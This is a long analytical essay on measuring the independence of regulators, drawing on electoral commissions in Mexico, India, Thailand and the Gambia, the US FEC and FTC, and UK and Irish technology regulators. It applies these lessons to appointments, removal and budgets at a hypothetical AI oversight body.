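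Public trust is a poor measure of a regulator's independence. Kerr and Lührmann compared V-Dem's ratings of electoral commissions' autonomy with survey answers from 59,904 people, covering 47 elections, about how often officials count votes fairly. Average trust in a country had a correlation of 0.52 with autonomy. But after controlling for other factors, each extra point of autonomy went with about 0.33 more trust on a four-point scale, while each step up in how widely the media criticised the government went with about 0.43 less. A commission controlled by the government may therefore enjoy more trust, if the press rarely criticises the government, than a better commission whose faults are regularly reported. The public knows even less about AI oversight, so opinion polls on it would mostly measure media coverage.

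A less ambitious method is a checklist of the ways someone could influence a body, covering what the law provides and what happens in practice for each. *A new framework for understanding and assessing electoral commission independence* (2022), from the Westminster Foundation for Democracy, sets out a standard procedure of this kind for election observers, parties, journalists, civil society groups and researchers. It treats formal and informal independence separately and requires users to examine both.

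For the imagined AI regulator, one line of such a checklist might cover the minister's right to overturn decisions "under certain conditions". The assessor would find the legal answer in the statute. For the practical answer, the assessor would find out how often the minister has used the power, what reasons the minister gave, and whether the regulator has ever changed a decision after a threat to use it. If no minister has used the power in 15 years, it might no longer matter, or the regulator might be avoiding decisions that a minister would overturn. Interviews are often the only way to find out which explanation is right.

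This makes checklists useful for finding weak points but poor for ranking agencies. They measure the risk of influence, and an agency at high risk may still act independently if it has a brave director and a minister with no interest in AI. Hanretty and Koop also considered detailed comparison too complex to carry out for enough regulators to allow statistical analysis, so they used dates instead.

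### Does the law produce the practice?

Governments write independence into statutes on the assumption that it will change behaviour. Hanretty and Koop tested this assumption by comparing their scores for independence in practice with scores for formal independence, which run from 0 to 1. They adjusted for the rule of law and for the number of veto players (actors, such as coalition partners, whose agreement a government needs to act).

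They found that formal independence matters, but not much. Going from 0 to 1 on the formal scale, a bigger change than any reform makes, goes with an increase of 1.05 to 1.12 in independence in practice. A typical difference between two regulators' statutes (one standard deviation, or 0.22) goes with an increase of about 0.2 on the practical scale, or a quarter of a standard deviation. In terms of jobs, the same difference goes with about four percentage points less political vulnerability. A typical difference in the rule of law, roughly the gap between Spain and the United Kingdom, has about twice the effect of a typical difference in statutes.

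Hanretty and Koop calculate that Greece would have to both become as law-abiding as Norway and give its financial markets regulator the third-strongest statute in the sample to make the regulator as independent in practice as its German counterpart. They are still optimistic, because a parliament can amend a statute in a few months, while nobody knows how to improve the rule of law that quickly.

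Even this modest effect is fragile. Before any adjustment, formal independence and independence in practice were almost uncorrelated (0.03). Both results can be right only if strong statutes were more common where the rule of law was weaker or governments faced fewer veto players, which would have hidden the statutes' effect. This is plausible, since a government that investors distrust has more reason to promise independence in writing. But the finding then depends on making the right adjustments, although a different measure of the rule of law gave similar results. It also depends on the six-month cut-off. With nine or 12 months, the effect of formal independence just misses even the lenient 10 per cent threshold for statistical significance.

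Maggetti (2007) reached a different conclusion for regulators in ten West European countries, where formal independence was not an important influence. Regulators there were more independent in practice if they were older, belonged to European networks of regulators, or worked in countries with more veto players. Hanretty and Koop confirmed the role of veto players but found no significant effect of age. Together, the two studies suggest that a good statute probably helps a little in Western Europe but is not enough on its own to make a regulator independent in practice.

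### Conflicting results for electoral commissions

Election researchers usually study a slightly different question, whether countries with formally independent commissions have better elections. The findings reviewed in Alderman and Alexander's *Election commissions and non-democratic outcomes* (2021) seem to depend on which countries are studied. Hartlyn and colleagues (2008) found a positive effect in Latin America, and Fall and colleagues (2012) found one in Africa. Among the global studies, Birch (2011) found a negative effect, while Norris (2015) and van Ham and Garnett (2019) found no direct effect.

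Birch and Van Ham studied the largest sample here, 1,047 national elections under 156 electoral regimes between 1990 and 2012. Formal independence had a slightly negative effect on election quality that was not statistically significant. Independence in practice, as rated by V-Dem's experts, had a strong effect. Moving from the lowest to the highest rating was associated with a 1.3-point improvement in election quality on a scale from 0 to 4. The experts judged the electoral commission fully impartial in 29 per cent of the elections and clearly under the government's control in 12 per cent.

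Regional and global studies may conflict partly because they compare different sets of countries. A global comparison sets independent commissions in young democracies against interior ministries in countries such as Denmark and Sweden, where elections were clean anyway. Countries within Latin America or Africa are more alike. Countries also tend to create an independent commission because their elections have gone wrong, as Birch and Van Ham point out. That would make independent commissions look useless or harmful even if they helped.

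Crude measurement may also be part of the explanation. Birch and Van Ham recorded formal independence as a yes or a no, from a list compiled in 2006, and applied it to elections from 1990 to 2012. By that standard, two-thirds of the countries had independent commissions, whether their commissioners had secure ten-year terms or served at the president's pleasure. Their result is good evidence against relying on the label "independent", but much weaker evidence about particular legal protections.

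van Ham and Garnett, in *Building Better Electoral Management*, set out to fix this with a detailed survey of more than 50 commissions in 2016 and 2017. Their published study of 2019 divided formal independence into four parts (institutional, personnel, financial and functional) and tested whether each part led to independence in practice. The relation was still weak. In a summary of the wider project, James, Loeber and colleagues (2019), in *Who runs elections and how can they be improved*, conclude that independence in practice goes with significantly better elections, and that changing a commission's legal design should be only one of several ways to strengthen it. Since better data did not make the link much stronger, crude measurement is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

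Van Ham and Lindberg's 2015 study is a notable exception. According to Alderman and Alexander, it found that formal independence significantly improved elections in non-democratic countries, where one might expect the law to matter least. The question is still open, because Norris found no such effect and suggested that independent commissions under these regimes may be just for show.

### When other institutions make up for a weak commission

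Some countries hold fairly clean elections even though the government controls the electoral commission. Birch and Van Ham asked whether courts, the media and civil society groups were overseeing elections in the commission's place. If so, these institutions should affect election quality most where the commission is least independent.

Independent courts, free media and free civil society each had their strongest effect on election quality where the commission's rating was lowest. The effect of courts and civil society disappeared at a rating of about 2, the middle of the scale, and the effect of free media disappeared at about 3. Partly independent courts and partly free civil society made no significant difference, but partly free media still helped.

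The Gambia is one of their examples. From 1996 the president chose the members of its electoral commission, and the commission's rating rarely exceeded 1.5. In 2005 the commission decided to let people with a voter's card vote in by-elections even if they were not on the main register. Four opposition parties sued. The day before the vote, the High Court ruled against the commission because the practice could enable fraud. Scholars describe the courts in those years as the only institution the government had not brought under its control. Election quality held up fairly well until 2011 and then declined.

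The evidence for substitution is strongest for the media. When V-Dem's ratings replace the original data on courts, media and civil society, the substitution effect of civil society is no longer significant. The effect of the courts weakens in a test of whether a few countries drive the result. The Gambian case shows how substitution can work, but Birch and Van Ham chose it because it fits the pattern.

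If the same holds for AI, a weak regulator would do less damage in a country where developers can sue and journalists can investigate. However, the Gambian opposition knew what the commission had decided and had a published election law to quote against it. Secrecy weakens these outside checks as well as the regulator, because a developer who has never seen the rules of a review has much less to take to court, and a journalist has less to report.

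### Independent of the government, captured by someone else

Thailand's electoral commission shows how most of these measures can fail at once. Alderman and Alexander describe a body with nearly every protection a drafter could want. The constitution guarantees its independence, and its commissioners serve a single seven-year term, are hard to remove, and control their own budget. The government has no formal role in choosing them.

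But it matters who does choose them. After the populist Thaksin Shinawatra came to power in 2001, a highly politicised process produced new commissioners, and the Supreme Court later jailed three of the five for electoral malfeasance. The army overthrew Thaksin in 2006, and the junta picked the next commissioners, who served until 2013. They brought cases that led the courts to dissolve two pro-Thaksin parties, while their case against the rival Democrat Party was slower and had much less evidence. To stop elected politicians from capturing the commission again, the military-drafted constitution of 2007 gave judges, who were hostile to Thaksin, more say in later appointments. The commissioners chosen under it in 2013 were openly reluctant to organise the 2014 snap election, which Thaksin's sister had called as prime minister.

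Alderman and Alexander argue that formal independence made this capture possible. If the government had controlled the commission, pro-Thaksin parties would have gained control of it whenever they won an election. That might not have made Thai elections any fairer, but the military, the monarchy and the bureaucracy could not have kept control of the commission for so long.

The turnover rate would not have indicated a problem. Four sets of commissioners served between 1997 and 2018, averaging just over five years each. Counting each set as one head gives a rate of 0.19, the same as the average for West European regulators. The political vulnerability measure would also mislead, because commissioners who stay in place when an elected government takes office look independent on it, even if the people who chose them are outside the government.

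Someone applying these measures to an AI oversight body should therefore first find out who has real power over appointments, and then count what happens when *that* group changes. It may be the cabinet, a security agency, or a committee on which the companies have a majority.

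## How appointment and removal rules transmit influence

A politician who controls appointments can shape a regulator's decisions without giving it an order. The simplest way is to choose a director who already agrees with the government. The politician can also let the director hope for a second term or a better job afterwards, or can threaten dismissal.

Selection is the hardest form of influence to detect. Suppose the minister in charge of the imagined AI regulator appoints a director who sincerely thinks the critic's company is reckless, and the director holds back that company's model for three months for that reason. Nobody told the director to do this, and the director never had to consider what the minister wanted. Strictly speaking, this director is politically independent, but the agency could still be captured if the government draws every director from the same small circle.

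The influence of hope depends more on timing. The imagined director has a five-year term that the minister can renew once. If the director favours the friendly company in the fifth year, the hope of a second term is a plausible motive. If the director does so early in the second term, the motive must be something else. A ban on reappointment removes this motive, but the director may still want to become a judge, an ambassador or a company's head of policy.

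Counting dismissals misses cases where the threat of dismissal was enough to make a regulator comply. Removal rules also affect how quickly a new government can gain control of a regulator's board. On a board of five with staggered seven-year terms, a seat falls vacant about every 17 months. A government with no allies on the board would wait roughly three to four years for a majority if no member left early. If it could dismiss members at will, it could remove its opponents on its first day.

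### Appointment by the government: India

Hanretty and Koop found that, across regulators, the appointing authority does not track the rest of formal independence. But it can matter a great deal to a particular body. India's constitution has the president appoint the members of the Election Commission, subject to any law that Parliament makes. Parliament made no such law for more than 70 years, so in practice the government of the day chose them.

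Government appointment did not always produce obedient commissioners. T. N. Seshan, whom the government appointed chief election commissioner in 1990, became famous for enforcing campaign rules against every party. In 1993 a later government added two more commissioners, who could outvote him. Seshan kept his job and his removal protection, but he lost sole control of the commission.

In *Anoop Baranwal v. Union of India*, decided in March 2023, the Supreme Court examined the appointment process, including the appointment of Arun Goel, a senior civil servant. The seat had been empty for about six months when the government completed the whole procedure within a day in November 2022, just after Goel took voluntary retirement. The court left Goel in office but ordered that, until Parliament legislated, the president should appoint commissioners on the advice of the prime minister, the leader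 of the opposition and the chief justice.

Parliament passed a new Act that December, before the court's committee had made any appointments. The Act replaced the chief justice with a cabinet minister nominated by the prime minister, which gave the government two of the three votes. The government argued that the court had meant its committee only to fill a gap until Parliament acted, and that a commission's independence does not depend on having a judge on the selection committee. Both points are reasonable, and Seshan's record supports the second. But the opposition leader can now object to an appointment without being able to block it.

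The committee first chose commissioners in March 2024, weeks before a general election. Its opposition member, Adhir Ranjan Chowdhury, objected that he received the shortlist of six names only minutes before the meeting. The Supreme Court declined to suspend the Act while considering challenges to it.

The Act lets the government control who is selected as a commissioner but protects commissioners fairly strongly once they are appointed. They serve up to six years and cannot have a second term, and removing the chief commissioner is as hard as removing a Supreme Court judge. But an ordinary commissioner can hope for promotion to chief, which the same committee decides. Gyanesh Kumar, one of the two commissioners chosen in 2024, became chief in February 2025 over the opposition leader's dissent. By convention the most senior commissioner gets the post, so his promotion is weak evidence that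 he was being rewarded.

### Party quotas: Mexico

Mexico tried to end government control over running elections by giving the parties a joint say over appointments. From 1996, a council of nine ran its Federal Electoral Institute. The councillors had no party affiliation, served seven-year terms and needed a two-thirds vote in the lower house of Congress to be appointed. By informal agreement, each participating party proposed councillors roughly in proportion to its seats, and any other participating party could veto a nominee.

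Estévez, Magar and Rosas (2008), in *Partisanship in non-partisan electoral agencies and democratic compliance*, tested whether these non-partisan experts voted like their sponsors. They collected 1,699 council votes from October 1996 to July 2006. They set aside the 971 unanimous votes, which show no differences between councillors, and used the other 728 to estimate each councillor's position on a left–right line. They used item response theory, as Hanretty and Koop did for statutes, but with votes in place of questions. Councillors who often vote the same way end up close together on the line.

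Of the 20 councillors, 18 had positions consistent with their sponsors'. If sponsorship made no difference, differences this clear between the parties' nominees would occur about 1 per cent of the time or less, according to a statistical test for each of three periods.

Still, the councillors did not always vote along party lines. In the first period, the nominees of the left-wing Party of the Democratic Revolution (PRD) all voted the same way in only 8 per cent of contested votes. One of them, Barragán, had the most right-wing position on the council. In a later study, the same three researchers let councillors' positions change over time and found evidence "generally, but not entirely" consistent with their earlier account (Magar, Rosas and Estévez, 2022).

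Estévez and colleagues acknowledge that the votes alone cannot show whether the parties chose like-minded people or put pressure on councillors once they were in office. The parties certainly tried to apply pressure. A search of one newspaper's archive found 41 threats by parties to impeach councillors, and 13 of the 20 councillors received at least one. Protection from removal is of little use when the legislature can abolish the post. Congress never indicted any of the councillors, but its reforms of the election law cut short some or all of the terms of three of the four sets chosen since 1990.

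The councillors' later careers suggest that the hope of a future post could also influence them. Of the 11 who served between 1996 and 2003, six later received a post or a nomination through a party. Two left early in 2000 to join governments. Two others had come from the former ruling party, the PRI, but were later backed by the PAN, which had since won the presidency. If councillors expected this, they may have looked to whichever party was in power for their next post, rather than to their original sponsor.

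Estévez and colleagues think the parties trusted the council because each had its own people on it. In 2003, after negotiations with the PRD broke down, the other large parties chose a new council without it. The PRD said the institute lacked autonomy from the parties and refused to accept defeat in the 2006 presidential election. Party groups on the new council voted less cohesively than before, so the PRD's exclusion may have mattered more than any increase in partisan voting.

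This explanation is plausible but rests on one election. The PRD's candidate lost in 2006 by less than one percentage point, a margin that would tempt any party to dispute the count. A party that comes a distant third, as the PRD did in 2000, has much less to gain from a dispute.

### Supermajorities and expert panels

A two-thirds rule protects a commission only while no party or alliance holds two-thirds of the seats. The Rio Times (2026) reported that Mexico's lower house chose three councillors for the National Electoral Institute, which replaced the old institute in 2014, by 334 votes to 127 that April. The governing party, Morena, and its allies led the majority. The councillors have nine-year terms and will help run the 2027 midterms and the 2030 presidential election. The statute had the same kind of rule as in 1996, but the opposition no longer had a veto.

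Three years earlier, no one had a two-thirds majority and the parties could not agree, so Mexico fell back on a panel and a lottery. A technical committee of seven people from civil society shortlisted 20 candidates for four positions, and the chamber drew lots, according to Mexico News Daily. No party can influence a fair draw, so any influence has to come earlier, through the shortlist or the choice of panel. Another Mexico News Daily article cites claims in *El País* that some shortlisted candidates were close to a party.

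The lottery made Guadalupe Taddei president of the institute. Critics objected that two of her relatives held government posts. In a poll, 47 per cent of respondents had confidence in the process and 47 per cent had little or none. Three-quarters of Morena's supporters trusted it, compared with 39 per cent of opposition supporters. This gap is weak evidence about the lottery itself, since people may have approved of the process because they liked its result.

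A panel of judges or experts has a similar weakness. In Thailand, judges hostile to Thaksin helped choose election commissioners who were slow to organise an election that his sister had called. Many of the people qualified to sit on a panel for an AI regulator have worked for the companies it would oversee. An observer should ask who chose the panel, and check both its members and the person they pick for party and company ties.

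### An even split: the US Federal Election Commission

The US Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, has six seats, and no party may hold more than three. The commission needs four votes to open an investigation, issue a rule or give formal legal advice, so neither party can act alone. Under the original 1974 design, congressional leaders appointed four of the six voting members. The Supreme Court ruled this unconstitutional in 1976 (Garrett 2025, *Federal Election Commission*). The president now nominates all six and the Senate confirms them, although congressional leaders reportedly still suggest names.

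The obvious drawback of an even split is deadlock, but the measured amount of deadlock depends on which matters are counted. In *Supplemental Responses*, Cooksey, Dickerson and Trainor gave Congress figures for closed enforcement matters that the commission had considered in closed meetings between April 2019 and May 2023, as well as figures that included matters settled by a written vote without a meeting.

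| Matters counted | At least one split vote | Split on every vote except closing the file |
|---|---|---|
| 451 considered in meetings | 64% | 14% |
| The same, plus 168 settled by written vote | 46.7% | 10.3% |

From the same records, a critic can therefore report deadlock in 64 per cent of matters and a defender in 10 per cent. Cooksey and colleagues, then the commission's three Republicans, correctly argue that the higher figure exaggerates division, because commissioners often force a vote they expect to lose in order to put their view on record. But the lower figure can understate division, because it leaves out any matter where the commissioners split on the main allegation and agreed on a minor one. Cooksey's claim at a 2023 hearing that the commission reached "some kind of bipartisan agreement" in 90 per cent of matters has the same limitation (Roll Call, *Democrats rap FEC gridlock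 that Republicans say is a feature*, 2023).

A 2009 Congressional Research Service analysis found that only about 13 per cent of enforcement matters deadlocked, but that commissioners voted in partisan blocs in every deadlock. The Brennan Center, a think tank that favours stricter campaign finance rules, found that the commission failed to answer at least part of 4.9 per cent of requests for legal advice a year up to 2007, and 24.1 per cent a year from 2008. The rules on appointment and voting were the same in both periods, so the even split cannot fully explain the increase.

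Republicans who defend the design say it stops one party from using the commission against the other. This is a benefit, and the Thai commission shows what can happen without it. However, a deadlock usually means the accused party or candidate faces no penalty, so a side that breaks the rules more often gains more from the commission's inaction, even though both sides face the same voting rule.

The president and Senate can leave the commission without enough members to act, despite its even split. Cooksey resigned in January 2025 to work for Vice President Vance. At the end of that month, President Trump dismissed Ellen Weintraub, the commission's Democratic chair. A White House spokesperson said the president had decided who should chair the commission, and it was not Weintraub. Democratic senators called the dismissal illegal. Weintraub's term had expired in 2007, and Republicans had criticised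 her for staying so long, but the law lets commissioners remain until a successor arrives. Dickerson's resignation on April 30 left only three members, one fewer than the commission needs to act.

The president named no one for more than nine months after that, according to NOTUS's *Trump Put the FEC on Ice; Its Return Remains an Open Question* (2026). Trainor, a Republican, left in October 2025 to run for Congress, leaving only two Democrats in office. In February 2026 the president chose two Republicans, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson. *Padilla, Schumer, Colleagues Blast Trump for Nominating Only Republican Commissioners*, from Senator Padilla's office, gives the Democratic objection that he should have offered a bipartisan slate.

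Staff kept publishing campaign finance reports and receiving complaints. But without a quorum, the commission could not resolve enforcement matters, make rules or issue advisory opinions, as its chair explained in *Statement on One Year Without Quorum* (Broussard, 2026). By December it had a backlog of more than 300 enforcement matters, about a third of them close to the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties. If that limit passes while the commission lacks a quorum, the vacancies have the same effect as a decision to drop the case.

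*Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that a Senate committee approved the two nominees to the Federal Election Commission on party lines on December 1, 2026. The full Senate was due to vote on the evening of December 7, and Greenwood (2026), in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*, expected it to confirm them. Confirmation would give the commission two Republicans and two Democrats. With exactly four members, every action would need a unanimous vote, and one resignation would shut the commission down again.

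### When dismissal is hard, politicians choose more carefully

Strong removal protection makes it more important for a government to appoint the right person, since it can't easily correct a mistake. *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies* (Ennser-Jedenastik, 2016) tested whether governments respond by appointing more of their own allies. The study identified 786 people who became chief executives, deputies or board members of regulators in 16 West European countries between 1996 and 2013. Its main analysis covers the 684 with complete data, at 92 agencies.

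Ennser-Jedenastik found that government allies made up 35 per cent of appointees in the fifth of cases with the highest formal independence, compared with 14 per cent in the fifth with the lowest. An appointee counted as an ally if they had ties to a party then in government, for example as a member, candidate, office-holder or politician's aide. Ennser-Jedenastik measured formal independence by averaging the scores for the head and the board in Gilardi's index and multiplying by 100.

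The pattern held after adjusting for factors such as the agency's size and age, the country's rule of law and whether the post was chief executive. From the bottom of the observed range (0) to the top (87), the estimated chance of appointing a government ally rose from 3 per cent to 26 or 28 per cent, depending on the model. The odds of being an ally were almost three times as high for chief executives as for other appointees, which fits the idea that politicians take the most care over the most important posts.

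The imagined AI regulator's scores for its director (0.46) and board (0.16) average 0.31, or 31 on this scale. An ordinary reform that gave the board better protection, banned other government posts and set a limit of one reappointment would raise the average to about 47. In one of the two models, the chance that an otherwise typical board appointment goes to a government ally would then rise from about 7 to about 11 per cent. This assumes that the amendments themselves cause the change, which the study cannot establish.

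Politicised appointments could lead to strong statutes instead of the reverse, because governments with a reputation for patronage have more reason to promise independence in writing. Ennser-Jedenastik partly addresses this by comparing agencies within the same country. The differences between countries are large: half of Austria's 18 appointees were government allies, but none of the 53 in Denmark and Finland were. The independence score also combines dismissal rules with term length, reappointment and the appointing authority, so the study does not isolate the effect of removal protection.

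Party ties do not prove that an appointee will make biased decisions, and the study did not examine decisions. Gordon Borrie, who had a long career under Conservative governments and then became a Labour peer, shows that political views and regulatory behaviour can diverge. Still, the result undermines the assumption that a stronger statute keeps party politics out of a regulator.

Ennser-Jedenastik found in *Credibility vs. Control* that agency heads with ties to the opposition were less likely to keep their jobs in agencies with low formal independence, while high formal independence protected them. This gives governments an incentive to appoint allies to well-protected posts, because they can then keep some influence after losing an election. Low political vulnerability can therefore be a sign of successful selection, so anyone who calculates it should also look up the appointees' political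 careers.

### The end of removal protection at the US Federal Trade Commission

American law has recently moved in the other direction. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, has five commissioners with staggered seven-year terms. By statute, the president could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya without alleging any of these. The dismissal letters said their continued service was inconsistent with the administration's priorities.

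On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the FTC's removal protection violated the Constitution. The decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had upheld the protection. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president, and that the FTC exercises this power when it makes binding rules, imposes penalties and sues companies. He concluded that the president must be able to remove its officials, because they can only "remain accountable to the President, and the President to the people" if they are removable (quoted in Mayer Brown, *Supreme Court Overturns Independent Agency Removal Protections*, 2026).

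Justice Sotomayor, joined in dissent by Justices Kagan and Jackson, argued that the court had discarded settled precedent and a common type of agency that Congress had designed to be independent. According to *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026), she accused the majority of ending one of the oldest debates in American history on the authority of six justices. The dissenters warned that presidents could now dismiss the heads of many other agencies without cause, including agencies that regulate nuclear power and product safety. The majority did not define the outer limits of executive power, so lower courts will have to decide some of these cases one by one.

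The accountability argument has some force for general policy but is weaker for individual cases. If voters dislike an FTC policy, they can't vote out the commissioners, but they can vote against a president who could have replaced them. Few voters will choose a president because of one merger or one company's penalty, and a president who wants a particular case dropped need not say so in public. Removal at will gives the president the same power over a single investigation as over general policy, with no duty to explain which prompted a dismissal.

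Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority, raised the separate problem that Congress gave these agencies extensive powers when their leaders had some protection from the president, who now controls those powers too. He proposes returning the agencies' legislative powers to Congress and their judicial powers to the courts, which would weaken an AI regulator without making it more independent.

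The court treated the central bank differently on the same day. President Trump had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, in August 2025. A government housing official had accused her of falsifying bank documents to get a better mortgage before she joined the Federal Reserve. She denied it. In *Trump v. Cook*, the court voted five to four to leave in place an order keeping her in office while the lawsuit continued. It found that the Federal Reserve probably does not exercise executive power in the relevant sense, and that the statute entitled Cook to notice and a chance to respond.

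*Cook* is an interim ruling. The court did not decide whether the allegations were true or would justify dismissal, and the president can try again to dismiss Cook with a proper procedure. Four justices dissented for different reasons. Justice Thomas thought the statute did not require a hearing and that the Constitution let the president dismiss Cook at will. Justices Alito and Gorsuch objected to deciding so much at such an early stage, and Justice Barrett thought the lower court's order interfered too much with the president's removal power.

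The majority in *Cook* also offered a test that is useful for judging dismissals anywhere. According to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026), the test is whether the stated cause implies unfitness for the post or is a pretext for getting a "more congenial" replacement. An observer can check, for example, whether the government investigated similar accusations against officials it liked. Proof of misconduct would not settle the question of motive, because a true accusation can also be a pretext.

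After *Slaughter*, researchers can no longer score the FTC's formal independence from its statute alone. The text may still list three permitted grounds for dismissal, but they no longer bind the president. Similar protections would probably not bind the president in the case of an American AI regulator with its own power to make rules and impose penalties, although there may be partial ways around this, such as dividing its functions between bodies.

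Ennser-Jedenastik's argument suggests that a president who can dismiss regulators at will has less need to choose them carefully, because a bad choice is easy to undo. Party ties among American appointees might therefore become a less useful measure of political influence, while the threat of dismissal becomes more important. It's too early to test this prediction.

### Two appointments at technology regulators

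Governments can often influence a regulator without formally dismissing its leaders. In January 2025, when ministers wanted regulators to do more for economic growth, Marcus Bokkerink stepped down as chair of the UK's Competition and Markets Authority well before the end of his term. The Labour government did not accuse him of misconduct. The chancellor, Rachel Reeves, said Bokkerink had recognised it was time to make way for someone who shared the government's mission and strategic direction. The government appointed Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business, as interim chair.

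UK law lets a minister remove the authority's chair only on grounds such as misbehaviour. Because Bokkerink left without a formal dismissal, nobody had to show that such a ground existed. By the standard in *Cook*, the government was, on its own explanation, looking for a more congenial replacement. However, the government gave this explanation openly, and the explanation concerned general policy rather than a particular case. A government may reasonably want a competition authority to consider growth, but this one could have pursued that aim through published guidance and waited for the chair's term to end.

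There is little sign that the change produced immediate favours for large technology companies. A week later, an inquiry group at the authority provisionally recommended an investigation of Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses. In October 2025 the authority designated Google and Apple as companies subject to special competition rules. But these decisions are not a good test of the chair's influence. The cloud inquiry was under way before Gurr arrived, and independent panel members ran it. The authority had also already opened its investigation of Google's search business and planned the one into Apple's and Google's mobile platforms, which it opened two days after Gurr's appointment was announced. The new cases that the authority opened or declined to open would be more informative.

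Ireland's case concerns independence from industry more directly. In September 2025 the Irish government appointed Niamh Sweeney, a former lobbyist for Facebook and WhatsApp, as one of three data protection commissioners. Meta, which owns both, and several other large technology companies have their European headquarters in Dublin, so the Irish commission leads the enforcement of EU privacy law against them.

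The government said the state's public appointments service had run an open competition and recommended Sweeney for the post. Critics, including the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, replied that the selection panel had included a lawyer who had advised large technology companies. The council complained to the European Commission, which answered that member states are responsible for these appointments.

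An open competition is better evidence of a fair choice than a minister's private decision, but it does not show that the winner will be impartial toward a former employer. Sweeney's experience inside Meta may also help her know where to look for problems. To find out whether her appointment affected the regulator's independence from industry, an observer would need to know whether she takes part in decisions about Meta and whether Meta's cases now go differently from comparable cases against other companies. The two commissioners who serve alongside her also limit what she can do.

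The British and Irish appointments show that industry can also gain influence through appointments made by politicians, though neither is enough to establish capture. A removal rule aimed only at ministers therefore protects against only part of the problem.

### What an observer can record

Most of the evidence on appointments is public, if someone collects it at the time. For each post at an AI oversight body, it is worth recording:

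- **How long a seat stays empty**, and whether the body can act without it. The FEC lost its power to act for more than 19 months. In India, a seat was vacant for about six months and then filled within a day.
- **How many votes the government controls on the selection committee.** An opposition seat means little if the government can outvote it. The observer should also note when members received the shortlist and whether any of them objected.
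- **The appointee's ties to parties and regulated companies**, including family ties, and those of the people who drew up the shortlist.
- **Jobs after leaving**, and who offered them. In Mexico, the sponsor and the later patron were sometimes different parties.
- **The date of each early departure**, the reason each side gave, and the cases open at the time. Interim replacements deserve a separate entry, because they may be hoping for the permanent job.
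- **Threats of removal, even if nothing came of them.**
- **Changes to the law that end terms early or add seats**, since these can get around removal protection.

A single warning sign is weak evidence, because governments have ordinary reasons for most of these things. Civil servants retire, senates are slow, and people with industry experience are often the best qualified. It is more useful to compare how a government treats the regulator with how it treats bodies it cares less about, and with how its predecessors treated the regulator. For example, a record that begins in 2025 would make dismissals by American presidents look new, but President Biden dismissed the general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board on his first day in office in 2021.

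## Control through budgets, staff, access and ministerial direction

A government that cannot dismiss a regulator's director can still issue guidance that the regulator must consider, or leave it with too few staff to open a case. Companies have similar control over a regulator if they fund it or decide which of their models it may examine. Because the director stays in office, the turnover rate and political vulnerability would not reflect any of this.

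### How pressure enters a budget

A public body's budget normally goes through four stages: the body requests money, a ministry edits the request, the legislature votes, and the treasury releases the funds. Politicians can apply pressure at every stage.

A regulator's own head can weaken it by requesting too little money, even when its funding is protected from the legislature. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its money from the Federal Reserve, so it does not depend on a yearly vote in Congress. In February 2025 its new acting head, Russell Vought, who was also President Trump's budget director, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter. He said its balance of about $712 million was already excessive.

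A ministry's changes to a regulator's budget request are the hardest stage of the budget process to observe, because many governments publish only the figure they send to the legislature. Suppose an AI regulator asks for £40 million and the ministry cuts this to £30 million before anyone else sees the request. If parliament then votes for £30 million, the regulator will appear to have received everything it asked for.

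Some bodies avoid this edit by sending their budget requests to parliament. The UK's Electoral Commission submits its estimates to the Speaker's Committee, a group of MPs that can recommend more or less money. But ministers sit on the committee. According to Spotlight on Corruption, the government had a majority on it in the 2019–20 and 2020–21 sessions, and half the seats in September 2025. Jeffrey (2026), in *Why won't Labour give the Electoral Commission some teeth?*, supports an amendment now before the House of Lords that would stop any party from dominating the committee.

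Legislators can attach conditions to a budget as well as change its total. For several years starting in 2016, Congress barred the Securities and Exchange Commission from spending money to complete a rule on disclosing companies' political donations. The ban stopped one rule without restricting the agency's other work, so it would not be visible in the budget total.

Finally, the treasury can release the money late. If one of the imagined regulator's quarterly payments arrives three months late, the regulator may have to postpone hiring investigators. It could then end the year with unspent money, which the ministry could cite as a reason to shrink its budget. Anyone tracking a regulator should therefore record the sums requested, proposed, voted and spent, with the dates.

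### Telling a retaliatory cut from a low budget

A regulator can be underfunded for reasons other than punishment. A budget cut is retaliatory if politicians make it because they disliked one of the regulator's decisions. Retaliation is a greater worry for selective enforcement than underfunding alone, because staff learn from it which targets to avoid.

The most useful comparison is with similar agencies in the same year:

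gap = the agency's percentage change − the average percentage change at peer agencies

Suppose the imagined regulator fines the company whose owners are close to the government, and its next budget is 12 per cent lower. If its peers' budgets fell by 10 per cent on average, the gap is −2 percentage points, and the government was probably cutting spending generally. If their budgets rose by 2 per cent on average, the gap is −14 percentage points and needs an explanation.

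The number of peers also matters. If the size of each cut were random, the regulator would have the largest cut one time in six with five peers, but only one time in 20 with 19. An observer should choose the peers before looking at their budgets, because it is easy to find a few agencies that support either conclusion. The observer should also remove one-off costs before comparing the figures. An electoral commission's budget usually falls after a national election, so it is better to compare it with the budget at the same point in the previous electoral cycle.

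The test misses threats that worked. A regulator that drops a case to protect its budget may have no gap at all.

It is hard to tell whether a budget cut to Mexico's National Electoral Institute was retaliation or austerity. In spring 2021 the institute disqualified the governing party's candidate for governor of Guerrero over unreported spending. That November the lower house, where the governing party and its allies had a majority, cut about 4.9 billion pesos from the institute's request for 2022. President López Obrador and his party defended the cut as austerity and pointed to the high salaries of the institute's councillors.

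The institute had asked for about 18.8 billion pesos for its own work and got about 13.9 billion, roughly a quarter less. But about 5.7 billion of the request was for national votes that might not take place, including one on whether López Obrador should finish his term. Without this contingency money, the request was about 13.1 billion, less than the institute received. The one-quarter cut therefore overstates the damage to its routine work. It would be fairer to compare the routine budget with those of the courts and the human rights commission, whose requests the finance ministry also has to pass on unchanged.

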